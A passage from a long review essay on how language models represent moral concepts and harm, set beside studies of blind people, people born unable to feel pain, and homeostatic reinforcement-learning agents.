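"Life" gets no score in the first round because it has no direct link to "mother". After many rounds, it settles at 39% of the score for "mother". With $\alpha$ at 0.9, that would rise to 68%, so a higher $\alpha$ carries moral information further. The paper's main text gives a best value of 0.75 for the human network and 0.9 for Llama's, and concludes that the human network may transmit moral information more efficiently. Its appendix reverses these values, so the conclusion is unreliable.

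The next table shows how well the final scores correlated with the eMFD, after Xiang and colleagues had subtracted the starting scores.

| Foundation | People's associations | Llama's associations |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Sanctity | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Loyalty | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| All | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Llama's associations predicted the eMFD about as well as people's did, and slightly better on four of the five foundations. Xiang and colleagues suggest that this is because the eMFD and Llama both depend heavily on text, whereas people's associations also draw on other experience. The result shows that Llama tends to associate words with others of similar moral character, most clearly for care. Because both networks started with the same human-made scores, it doesn't show that Llama shares people's moral views.

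### Closer on virtues than on vices

Xiang and colleagues then added up each word's five scores and compared the ten most positive and ten most negative words for humans and Llama. The positive lists share "church", "religion", "priest" and "holy". The negative lists share only "disgusting". The other negative words are "traitor", "vomit", "hurt", "dirty", "pain", "bad", "thief", "gross" and "sick" for humans, and "betrayal", "prejudice", "cheating", "discrimination", "dishonest", "deception", "dishonesty", "racism" and "infidelity" for Llama.

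The human list is much more bodily, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to people's sensory and emotional experience. The underlying word associations only partly fit that explanation. For "vomit", people most often answered "puke", "sick", "gross" and "barf", while Llama's most common answers were "nausea", "sickness", "stomach" and "stomachache". Llama's answers describe inner sensation at least as well as people's, which are mostly synonyms for "vomit".

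Some of the other differences have little to do with experience. People's top response to "prejudice" was "pride", presumably because of Jane Austen's novel, while Llama's responses included "bias", "discrimination" and "bigotry". "Prejudice" therefore gets a worse score in Llama's network, where nearly all its neighbours are words for bad things, but this doesn't mean people mind prejudice less.

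Even where people and Llama agree on virtues, their associations can differ. "Priest" scored almost equally well in both networks, yet people's answers included "pedophile", which Llama never gave. For "religion", people mentioned "war" and "fear", while Llama mentioned "rituals" and "scripture". Assistant tuning may discourage the more negative answers, but Xiang and colleagues didn't test an untuned model.

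Xiang and colleagues also examined responses to the 50 worst words for each foundation. For care, 35% of people's responses were concrete, compared with 24% of Llama's, and people's responses were also more concrete for the other four foundations. The evidence that people's responses were more emotional is weaker. The study counted a response as emotional if it appeared in a list of arousal ratings for more than 13,000 English words. By this measure, 72% of people's responses and 61% of Llama's were emotional for care. But the list includes calm words as well as exciting ones, so this share mostly measures how many responses are in the list. The arousal ratings themselves did not differ significantly for care, fairness or loyalty. They were higher for people's responses on sanctity and for Llama's on authority.

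### Directions for care, loyalty and the rest

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for concept directions for the five original foundations inside seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each with and without assistant tuning. They used GPT-5-mini to expand the vignettes to more than 200 per foundation, plus a similar number about social norms, and experts checked the results. Each direction contrasts one foundation's vignettes with a comparison set, such as the social-norm vignettes.

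They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. These posts differ greatly from the vignettes, nearly all of which are single sentences beginning "You see". In all seven untuned models, posts about a foundation scored higher on its direction than non-moral posts did. The models therefore learned something about each foundation from predicting text, before any training as assistants.

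But the separation was modest. The best untuned model had an average AUC of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Typical scores across models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. Tagliabue and colleagues' pain directions scored much higher, but on an easier test, whose sentences were much like those used to define the directions. Yu and colleagues also reported each model's best layer, chosen from those where the difference had the expected sign. In the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, the difference had the wrong sign in a third of cases. Assistant tuning reduced this share to 4% and made care posts easier to separate, but it made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B.

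Sparse autoencoders gave more detail. Some of the features closest to the care direction in Llama responded to physical suffering, such as a description of maggots eating a rabbit alive, and others to emotional distress. Both are plausible parts of a concept of harm. Some of the other labels fit poorly. One "authority" feature responded to polite expert advice, including advice on clearing clutter, and a "fairness" feature responded to the grading of medical evidence.

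Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect answers by steering the models along them during a moral questionnaire. Scores for the matching foundation rose steadily with steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. For the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the reported slope of 1.42 implies that the strongest steering, a fifth of the typical activation size, raised scores by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale. But they measured only the matching foundation, so a direction that made the model agree more with every statement would also have raised these scores.

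A further experiment addresses part of this problem. The researchers steered the models along the difference between care and authority, then gave them a separate questionnaire about personal values and corrected for a general tendency to agree. The steering should have raised scores for values such as benevolence and lowered them for values such as conformity, and the change was in the predicted direction in 76% of cases. On a question about political views, only 4 of 14 models moved in the predicted liberal direction.

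### The predicted groups fail to appear

Yu and colleagues conclude that their results support moral foundations theory over a single dimension of harm, but the results in their appendix complicate this conclusion. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and loyalty and authority were close together in all 14. Sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12. The foundations fell roughly into three clusters: care alone, sanctity alone, and fairness with loyalty and authority.

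This grouping differs from the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations, but that division doesn't appear consistently in people either. Yu and colleagues cite research in which the relations between foundations vary considerably across societies. They attribute the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority to training that rewards compliance. A simpler explanation may be that some vignettes violate more than one foundation. For example, a student who copies exam answers both cheats and disobeys the school.

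*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied the relations between foundations more directly, in three untuned models from the research institute Ai2. For each of six foundations, Claude wrote 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson then trained a linear probe for each foundation to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones, and used the probe's weights as the direction for that foundation.

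The average cosine similarity between two foundations' directions was 0.26 in the main model, OLMo-2 1B. Suppose each direction $w_i$ consists of a common part $m$ and a separate part $u_i$, all of length 1 and with the parts unrelated to one another:

$$w_i = \sqrt{c}\,m + \sqrt{1-c}\,u_i, \qquad w_i \cdot w_j = c.$$

A similarity of 0.26 then means that about a quarter of each direction's squared length is common to all six. The foundations are therefore related but distinct. Directions for six non-moral distinctions, such as tense and sentiment, had an average similarity of only 0.013, so the common part doesn't come from the method alone.

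The common part might be a general concept of harm, as one would expect from Schein and Gray's theory, but it might also be emotional intensity. Moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, and sentiment was the only one of the six non-moral distinctions that concerned feeling. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this gap and suggests comparing several emotional but non-moral concepts. The emotional explanation is worth taking seriously because the pain directions overlapped heavily with negative emotion when Tagliabue and colleagues compared both with neutral sentences.

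Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the individualizing and binding groups either, but the test had little power. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only

$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{6}{3} = 10$$

ways. Even if the predicted grouping had fitted best of all, the $p$-value would have been 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the main model, the predicted grouping never ranked higher than fourth of the ten, and $p$ was at least 0.40. The result gives no support to the predicted grouping, but it can't rule out a weak version of it.

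Care and sanctity fell into the same cluster in 10 of 16 layers, which was the most consistent pattern. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protecting something, whether people or sacred things. Yu and colleagues found sanctity far from care in most of their models, so the pairing may depend on the models, the sentences or the method.

Reblitz-Richardson also calculated new directions from the original vignettes, using five per foundation in a larger model, OLMo-2 7B. The resulting care direction had a similarity of only 0.19 with the care direction from Claude's sentences, and the two authority directions had a similarity of 0.07. By comparison, directions for different foundations had an average similarity of 0.41 when they all came from Claude's sentences. Five vignettes give a noisy direction, which must explain some of the low similarity. Still, a direction labeled "care" may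 reflect a particular set of sentences as much as the concept.

Reblitz-Richardson also had Claude write 300 dilemmas that set one foundation against another, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's agony. On average, the directions for the two foundations accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents the conflict itself. Some of it must reflect style, though, because the dilemmas are short narratives and the other sentences are plain statements.

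Neither study settles the dispute between the two theories. Schein and Gray accept that people can tell betrayal from indecency, but argue that people condemn both to the extent that they see harm in them. Under either theory, there would be separate directions for betrayal and indecency, if only because the scenes concern different things. A better test would measure how far each vignette lies along a direction for perceived harm, then check whether this predicts how severely the model judges violations of loyalty and sanctity, as well as of care.

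### How severely models judge each kind of wrong

Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 vignettes from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), and compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. The models ranked the moral foundations in roughly the same order as people did. On average, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely, with the largest difference on loyalty.

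For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Ratings of ordinary words showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because Xu and colleagues asked what people experience, while Kirgis asked how wrong an act is, which the assistant can answer with its own judgment. A capable model could probably predict the average American's rating quite well and still give a different one.

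The human average also combines the answers of people who disagree. The models' pattern resembles that of American liberals, who also put more weight on care and fairness, so the pattern doesn't show that models have an unusual concept of loyalty. Kirgis suggests models may give loyalty less weight because it often conflicts with honesty, which companies directly train models to show. The study can't confirm this or identify the stage of training responsible, and it relies on a single human sample.

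### What a care direction leaves out

Yu and colleagues found care directions in untuned models that transfer roughly from scenes of mockery to Reddit text. Such a model has learned more about care than a set of example sentences. But almost every care vignette contains both suffering and someone to blame for it, so a direction that responded only to suffering would perform nearly as well.

Knowing what cruelty is requires more than recognising suffering. A nurse and a bully can cause the same pain with the same needle, and kicking a doll can look just like kicking a child. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) proposes that the template for a moral wrong involves two minds, one that intends the act and one that suffers from it. Researchers could test whether a care direction represents this relation by keeping the injury the same and changing only the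 intention or the victim, much as Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose of a painkiller. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Reblitz-Richardson ran this test.

They also didn't compare the care direction with a pain direction in the same model. If a model's concept of cruelty depends on its concept of pain, removing the pain direction should make it worse at distinguishing cruelty from rudeness. If the removal made no difference, the model might have learned which acts people call cruel without connecting them to what the victim feels.

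Human moral judgement may also involve the judge's body. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* (Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, 2022) divides the feelings involved into gut arousal and appraisals, such as how disgusting an act seems. A text-trained model can learn appraisals from what people write, so it could rate the man with the frozen chicken as disgusting as people do without having anything like gut arousal.

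## People who know an experience only from others

Some people lack one kind of experience from birth and learn about it from others, as people born blind learn about colour and people born unable to feel pain learn about toothache. They are the nearest human parallel to a text-trained model, because they have to rely on other people's words in place of the experience.

The philosopher John Locke doubted that words could teach a blind person what colour terms mean. He thought a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but suppose that "yellow" meant their texture, as Kim, Elli and Bedny recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019).

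### What blind people know about colour

In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested this view with 20 adults who had been blind from birth and 19 sighted adults. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the three experiments. Participants first named common colours for 54 objects. Some were natural objects, such as strawberries, some were artificial objects whose colour serves a purpose, such as stop signs, and some were artificial objects whose colour doesn't, such as books. Nearly all the sighted participants said that bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did.

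The blind participants understood colour better than they knew such facts, more or less the opposite of what Locke would have expected. Both groups thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably be the same colour, and that two books were less likely to be. They also explained objects' colours in similar ways. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) gives the example of a blind person who says that polar bears are black because black absorbs heat and keeps them warm. The explanation shows a good understanding of what black does, even though the colour is wrong.

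People could have heard that stop signs are all red, so another experiment used invented objects. Participants imagined exploring a remote island where people use green gems called "Enly" for power and yellow devices called "Kanpa" to spray odourless chemicals. They then guessed how likely the next object of each kind was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted participants again answered similarly. This is the study's best evidence that blind people have a general understanding of colour, because they couldn't have remembered the answers. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny concludes that conversation conveys this kind of understanding better than it conveys arbitrary facts about colour.

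### Word statistics or inference

In a 2019 study, Kim and colleagues asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. They calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

Blind participants did best on shape and worst on colour, even though sighted participants described the piles they had sorted by colour briefly and consistently ("black and white", for example) and gave long, varied descriptions of shape. If blind people mainly remembered what sighted people tell them, they should have done best on colour, which is easier to describe. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches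 are birds can work out that they have feathers and wings, but not what colour they are.

The blind participants' errors fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape from the other two, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

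The study led to an exchange of letters in its journal, *PNAS*. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan used word vectors, which are computed only from how words occur together in text. Distances between the animals' vectors correlated with how both groups sorted the animals by shape, texture and colour. The vectors also contained information about which animals are related, so even people who infer an animal's appearance from its kind could have learned the kinds from word statistics.

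In *Reply to Lewis et al.* (2019), Kim and colleagues agreed that language is probably a key source of this knowledge, but they did not agree that people learn it by tracking which words occur together. On every dimension, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the vectors. The vectors also led to errors that no person made, such as classifying goldfish as having feathers.

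In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) questioned the assumption that people often mention what is easy to describe. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for colour words describing the 30 animals. For 23 of them, the most frequent colour was not the typical one, as in "white elephant". Blind people might therefore learn from descriptions after all, but do badly on colour because the descriptions mislead them.

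But Kim and colleagues pointed out in *Reply to Ostarek et al.* (2019) that blind participants named an animal's typical colour more often than any other. They had evidently not just absorbed the colour most often paired with each animal. Listeners can tell that a black sheep is an exception and the Pink Panther is a cartoon, so they don't conclude that sheep are usually black or panthers usually pink.

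Inference and word statistics, which the letters treat as competing explanations, are less distinct in a modern language model. Such a model can predict text better if it distinguishes the idiom "black sheep" from statements about the colour of sheep. The goldfish error is therefore evidence against simple word vectors, but not against everything a system could learn from text.

### Knowing a colour without using it

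Blind people can also use what they know about colour less than sighted people do when making other judgements. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier study in which blind people who said that bananas are yellow were less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging how similar two objects were. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, blind participants listed fewer perceptual features for animals than sighted participants did.

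Similarly, in *The Grounding Gap*, models could rate words for emotion but seldom listed emotions. The human results make it more plausible that a lack of experience can cause such a gap. But models also lack direct sensory experience, and they listed about as many sensorimotor properties as people did, so a lack of experience can't fully explain what they leave out.

Other evidence suggests that blind people's visual concepts differ from sighted people's but are not purely abstract. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers Born Deaf or Blind* reports that blind adults' brains respond differently to "rainbow", which they cannot perceive, than to either "rain" or "freedom". Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow, and Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found a weaker form of the same tendency in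 people blind since early in life.

### Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that the arrangement of colour words in text-only models partly matches that of colours in human perception. A more direct comparison requires giving blind people, sighted people and a model the same task.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults to estimate how many colours each of 60 objects would have. The objects formed 30 pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helps only one object do its job, for example by attracting children to the fairy tale book or distinguishing the flavours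 of the candies. The researchers asked the same questions of a 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts only text. They describe this version as also trained only on text, although Xu and colleagues counted GPT-4 among the models trained on images.

Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all estimated more colours for objects that benefit from having many. The human estimates correlated strongly with separate ratings of how useful many colours would be for each object (0.82 for blind participants and 0.84 for sighted participants). The table shows how well the two groups and GPT-4 agreed.

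| Comparison | All 60 objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blind people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

For the 60 objects, Hauptman and colleagues correlated each participant's answers with the average answers of 40 other sighted people, or with GPT-4's answers, then averaged the correlations. They concluded that GPT-4 does not fully match human performance. But this method favors the first two rows, because they compare individuals with an average of 40 people.

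A fairer standard is how well one person agrees with another. The paper reports agreement within each group as Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if everyone ranks the objects identically. For $k$ people, it implies an average correlation between two individuals of

$$\bar r = \frac{kW - 1}{k - 1}.$$

A $W$ of 0.57 implies that two sighted people correlate at about 0.55, and a $W$ of 0.54 implies about 0.51 for two blind people. GPT-4's correlation with individuals is only slightly lower, at 0.50. By the reasoning used for word ratings, GPT-4 would correlate with the sighted average at roughly $0.50/\sqrt{0.55} \approx 0.67$, which is higher than the typical blind participant's 0.59.

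The second column is more revealing because it uses averages for both human groups and measures how much more colourful one object is than its partner. GPT-4 agreed with blind people but not significantly with sighted people. Hauptman and colleagues don't report a test of whether the two correlations, 0.60 and 0.23, differ. A standard test for correlations that share a variable gives a $p$-value of about 0.03, so the difference is probably real, but it comes from one model and 30 pairs.

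Hauptman and colleagues take these results to mean that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colourfulness in partly different ways. The differences between pairs fit at least as well with an emphasis on what blind people and GPT-4 have in common. Both have to rely on language, while sighted people can remember the books they have seen, which would explain why sighted people agree so closely with one another. Still, similar answers don't show that blind people and GPT-4 used language in the same way. In one very odd answer, GPT-4 placed scrapbooking tape 4.75 standard deviations above its average, whereas sighted people placed it slightly below theirs.

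The participants' explanations differed too. One sighted person said of fairy tale books, "The ones we own are colorful", and a blind person said that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation of its answer about instruction manuals included the words "Most I've seen". It had never seen a manual, so it must have picked up how sighted people explain their answers along with the facts.

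GPT-4 also has different strengths from blind people. It correctly gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, while half of the blind participants in the 2021 study didn't say that bananas are yellow. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that a model can rely on memory where a person has to infer, because it has read so much more. Their experiment used familiar objects, so correct answers could come from either memory or inference. Newly invented objects, like those on the imaginary island, would test this better.

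### Judging pain without having felt it

Second-hand knowledge might leave out more about pain than about colour, because pain is unpleasant in itself, while colour matters to people mostly for what it tells them about other things. People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born with a nerve disorder that stops them from feeling it. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer compared how such patients and other people judge the pain of others. The Neurocritic (2006) reports in *Misery and Empathy* that the 12 patients showed no discomfort at prolonged pinpricks, strong pressure, or temperatures of 0°C and 50°C on their skin.

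One test was a questionnaire about painful situations, such as getting a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. The patients' ratings of how much these would hurt other people did not differ from those of the comparison group. The patients were also about as likely as other people to see pain in facial expressions.

The third test used video clips of accidents, including a skateboarder landing on his back and a woman falling forward on a treadmill. The clips did not show the victims' faces or include cries of pain. The patients gave these clips significantly lower pain ratings than other people did, and their ratings varied more. They also found the clips less upsetting.

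Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings also gave higher pain ratings, for both the faces and the accidents. The comparison group showed no such relationship. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people can recognise and empathise with pain they have never felt, but may greatly underestimate it when the victim shows no emotion, unless they are empathetic enough to compensate.

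With only 12 patients, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study gives only a rough idea of how much empathy matters. It also can't show that empathy caused the higher ratings. Patients who had spent more time listening to others describe their injuries might have become both more empathetic and better informed.

The questionnaire is the test most like those that researchers give to language models, and it did not distinguish people who had felt pain from people who never had. A model's humanlike ratings of painful situations are therefore no evidence that it feels pain. Nor must a model's poor ratings for bodily sensations result from its lack of feeling, since people can learn at least some of this information from others.

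### What the patients' brains show

Many researchers had thought that people understand someone else's pain by partly reactivating their own pain system, much as Barsalou's theory would suggest. Danziger and two colleagues tested this in 2009 by scanning the brains of 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 other people as they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that the videos activated the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex in both groups. These two areas also respond when people feel pain themselves.

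The patients had never felt pain, so activity in these areas doesn't have to be a simulation of pain. Danziger's team suggested that the activity reflects how unpleasant and emotionally significant the scene is. The same areas respond to grief and social exclusion, which the patients could have experienced.

However, stronger activity in these areas was associated with greater bodily arousal only in the comparison group. In the patients, but not the comparison group, empathy scores correlated with activity in midline brain areas that help people take another person's perspective. The patients may therefore have reached a similar understanding in a different way. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* adds that the patients' brains may have developed unusually, so they may not show how other people process pain.

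One way around that problem is to dull pain temporarily in people who normally feel it. That paper reports that doing so with hypnosis also reduced their brains' responses to other people's pain, which suggests that feeling pain and responding to others' pain are connected in most people. But *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain in a Somatosensory Specific Way* found no such connection for individual body parts. Researchers used a placebo gel to reduce pain in the right hands of 45 participants, who then showed no less empathy for injuries to right hands than for injuries to left hands. This counts against the idea that people simulate another person's pain in the matching hand, but a comparison between hands couldn't detect a general reduction in empathy.

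### How far the parallel goes

Blind people and the patients lack one kind of experience, whereas a text-trained model lacks every kind. As Yang and colleagues point out, blind people still have touch and hearing. That may be one reason blind participants did better on shape than on colour. Locke thought a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, because she had felt other shapes with her hands. The patients could still feel pressure and knew what it was like to be frightened or sad.

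These differences matter for Harnad's claim that learning from descriptions depends on direct experience. A blind person who learns that black absorbs heat has felt warmth. Her success is strong evidence against Locke but compatible with Harnad's claim, because it doesn't show that a system could learn all its concepts from descriptions.

People also learn through conversation. A blind child can ask why a stop sign is red, and her parents can correct a misunderstanding or point out what she would otherwise miss. A model learns mostly from text that strangers wrote for each other, often assuming that the reader could see and feel.

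However, a language model learns from far more text than a person does. Someone who heard or read 20,000 words a day would get through about 290 million in 40 years, roughly a thousandth of what a model may learn from. The extra text could make up for some of the missing experience, especially for facts that people mention only occasionally, such as the colour of an axolotl. It would help less with experiences that people rarely describe because everyone already knows what they feel like.

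Researchers could look for such omissions by adapting the accident videos. They could give models and people plain descriptions of accidents that state how a person landed but not whether he cried out, then ask how much each accident would hurt. A second version would include the victim's reaction. If a model depends on other people's reactions as the patients seemed to, it should underestimate pain in the first version but not in the second. Claude's response to the dangerous dose of Tylenol shows that a model can recognise a threat that the user does not express. However, that test concerned danger, which people can work out from medical facts, rather than how much something hurts.

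## Does caring about harm require feeling?

People who cannot feel pain can still be frightened or sad, and they can draw on those feelings when they see someone hurt. A language model may have no feelings at all. It could recognise that a scald hurts, and say that nobody should scald a child, without the child's pain mattering to it. Some philosophers and neuroscientists would expect such a system to hold its values about suffering only superficially. The full argument draws on several authors and has five steps:

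1. Someone who values other people's welfare is moved by their suffering, and doesn't just classify it as bad.
2. Being moved by suffering means feeling something, such as distress, pity or guilt.
3. Feelings come from the regulation of a living body that can come to harm.
4. A language model has no such body.
5. A language model's values about suffering are therefore only learned patterns of speech and behaviour, which may fail in situations its training did not cover.

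The last step predicts how a model will behave, which follows from the other four only if feeling alone can guide conduct in situations that learned patterns don't cover. The argument also tends to conflate the claims that feeling is needed to recognise harm, to be moved by it, and to extend concern to unfamiliar cases. These capacities can exist separately. A torturer, for example, can recognise pain very well without being moved by it.

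### Moral judgement as feeling

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement depends on emotion. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume explained how one person's pain affects another. We can't observe the pain itself, so we infer it from its causes or outward signs and so form an idea of it. Sympathy then makes the idea so vivid that it becomes a feeling of our own. Hume wrote that the preparations for surgery, such as laying out the instruments and heating the irons, would distress him before the operation had begun. A language model can make the inference, as Claude did with the Tylenol overdose. On Hume's account it would still lack the feeling, and he thought reason alone never moves anyone to act.

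Shaun Nichols's *Sentimental Rules* (2004) gives emotion a more limited role, arguing that moral judgement combines rules with an emotional response to what they forbid. In an earlier experiment, Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water glass before drinking from it. They judged this worse than an ordinary breach of manners, and were more likely to say it would be wrong even if the host allowed it. Nobody suffers, so disgust seems to give the rule its extra force. A model without feelings would have only the rules, although it could learn from text which ones people take most seriously.

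In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), Jesse Prinz argues that to judge an act wrong is to have a sentiment about it, a disposition to feel angry when others do it and guilty when one does it oneself. He also holds that emotions are perceptions of changes in the body. If both theories are right, a system without a body can't make moral judgements and can only report other people's. Sentimentalists who reject Prinz's theory of emotion can avoid this conclusion.

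### Giving a machine something to lose

Some neuroscientists support the third step of the argument. They trace feelings to homeostasis, the process that keeps temperature, blood sugar and other inner conditions within the limits a body needs to survive. One of them, Antonio Damasio, co-wrote *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* with Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025). They distinguish external embodiment, which lets a system act on the world, from internal embodiment, which lets it monitor and regulate its own state. Robotics research concentrates on the external kind. Kadambi and colleagues argue that models also need the internal kind, and that safety could then emerge from "shared sensitivity to homeostatic variables".

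One proposal is to give a model variables such as energy, thermal stress and arousal, which would change over time and affect what it finds rewarding. Researchers could then test whether the model would rest or look for "food" when this conflicted with its task, and whether it would share resources with an agent in distress. Proponents hope such models would be less likely to act in ways that look sociopathic or indifferent to others.

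The paper appeared in the journal *Neuron* in April 2026. In *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), Kadambi says that current systems have no built-in penalties, whereas the need to survive restrains animals. In UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, co-author Marco Iacoboni adds that without them a system has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors, resist manipulation or behave consistently". The new internal signals could track uncertainty, confidence or processing load, and would not have to copy biology.

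A signal for uncertainty might well make a model more willing to admit that it doesn't know something, but it is harder to see how it would make the model care about a user's scalded wrist. Internal penalties give a system a reason to look after itself, which can conflict with looking after others, as when an exhausted nurse becomes short with her patients. In the paper's own demonstration, several models failed to see a human figure in a pattern of dots, especially when the researchers rotated it by 20 degrees. This is a failure of perception and has little bearing on whether the models would treat people well.

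Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that feeling requires a vulnerable body but doubts that a robot's body would be enough. Organisms must constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive, and evolution has given them internal signals that stand in for the threat of death. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. A robot's body, by contrast, is mostly hard, inert material and needs only electricity. Heylighen thinks cameras and arms could in principle connect a robot's words to the world but would not give it feelings. He doesn't restrict feeling to living things, but thinks nobody can yet build an artificial system with the necessary complexity and sensitivity. By this standard, adding an energy variable to a language model would presumably be far from enough.

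Heylighen also argues that natural selection made organisms selfish because they had to compete for resources. If so, a machine with its own needs might start competing with people before it started caring about them.

### Agents that share each other's hunger

Kadambi and colleagues support their proposal with an experiment from *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024). The experiment is based on studies of capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh. In the simplest version, only one of two simulated agents has access to food. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 at each step unless the agent gets food, and the episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. At each step, the agent with the food chooses whether to eat or pass food to its partner.

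Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, describe the set-up in full and extend it. An agent's need, $D$, is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Its reward at each step is the fall in need,

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1}),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The researchers compared four versions of the agent with the food. One knew and cared only about its own energy. One could also see its partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. A third could not see it, but half of the partner's need counted as its own:

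$$D = D_{\text{own}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

They call this coupling affective empathy. The fourth version had both.

Only the two coupled versions learned to keep both agents fed. The agent that could see its partner's hunger but did not share it rarely passed food. The agent with coupling alone passed food often, whether or not its partner needed it, while the one that could also see its partner's energy passed food mainly when that energy was low.

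The rewards explain why. The table shows the average immediate effect of each action when the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy, with $\beta = 1$.

| Action | Change in own need | Change in partner's need | Reward without coupling | Reward with coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass food | +0.29 | −2.94 | −0.29 | +1.18 |

Seeing the partner's hunger gives the agent more information but doesn't change its reward, so passing food is still a loss. Coupling makes passing food a gain, so the result was nearly inevitable once the researchers had chosen the reward. The result illustrates the difference between knowing about a need and having a motive to meet it, but it doesn't show that the motive has to be a feeling.

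The pattern held in two more complicated worlds. In one, the agent had to carry food along a row of five positions. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and an injury could leave either one unable to move until its partner gave it food. Without coupling, agents did not help in either world.

Yoshida and Man then removed the direct access to the partner's energy. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The agent with the food learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same method to its partner's. In the row of five positions, both agents survived for about 350 steps on average with cognitive empathy alone, 2,147 with coupling alone and up to 2,812 with both. The method relies on both agents expressing hunger in exactly the same way, which the researchers had arranged. A language model does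 not share a person's expressions in this way, so it could not use this method to learn what a wince means.

These agents are very different from a language model. Their only bodily state is a single number for energy, their networks have layers of 16 to 64 units, and they use no language. The experiment also lacks an important comparison with an agent that has no needs of its own and whose reward depends only on its partner's needs. By the same arithmetic, that agent would gain even more from passing food, because it would risk nothing. The agents helped because their reward included a term for another's welfare, and developers can add such a term without giving a system anything like a body. Training on human feedback already does something similar, though it rewards people's approval rather than their welfare.

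### Morality from reasons, rules and text

Rationalists hold that reason can show us what we owe each other and move us to do it. Kant tested a principle by asking whether one could will that everyone act on it. Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), starts from the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" A person whose foot is being crushed thinks that whoever is standing on it has a reason to move, not just that he wants them to. To be consistent, he must accept that he has the same reason to move when he is standing on someone else's foot. He can follow this argument without feeling anything for the other person.

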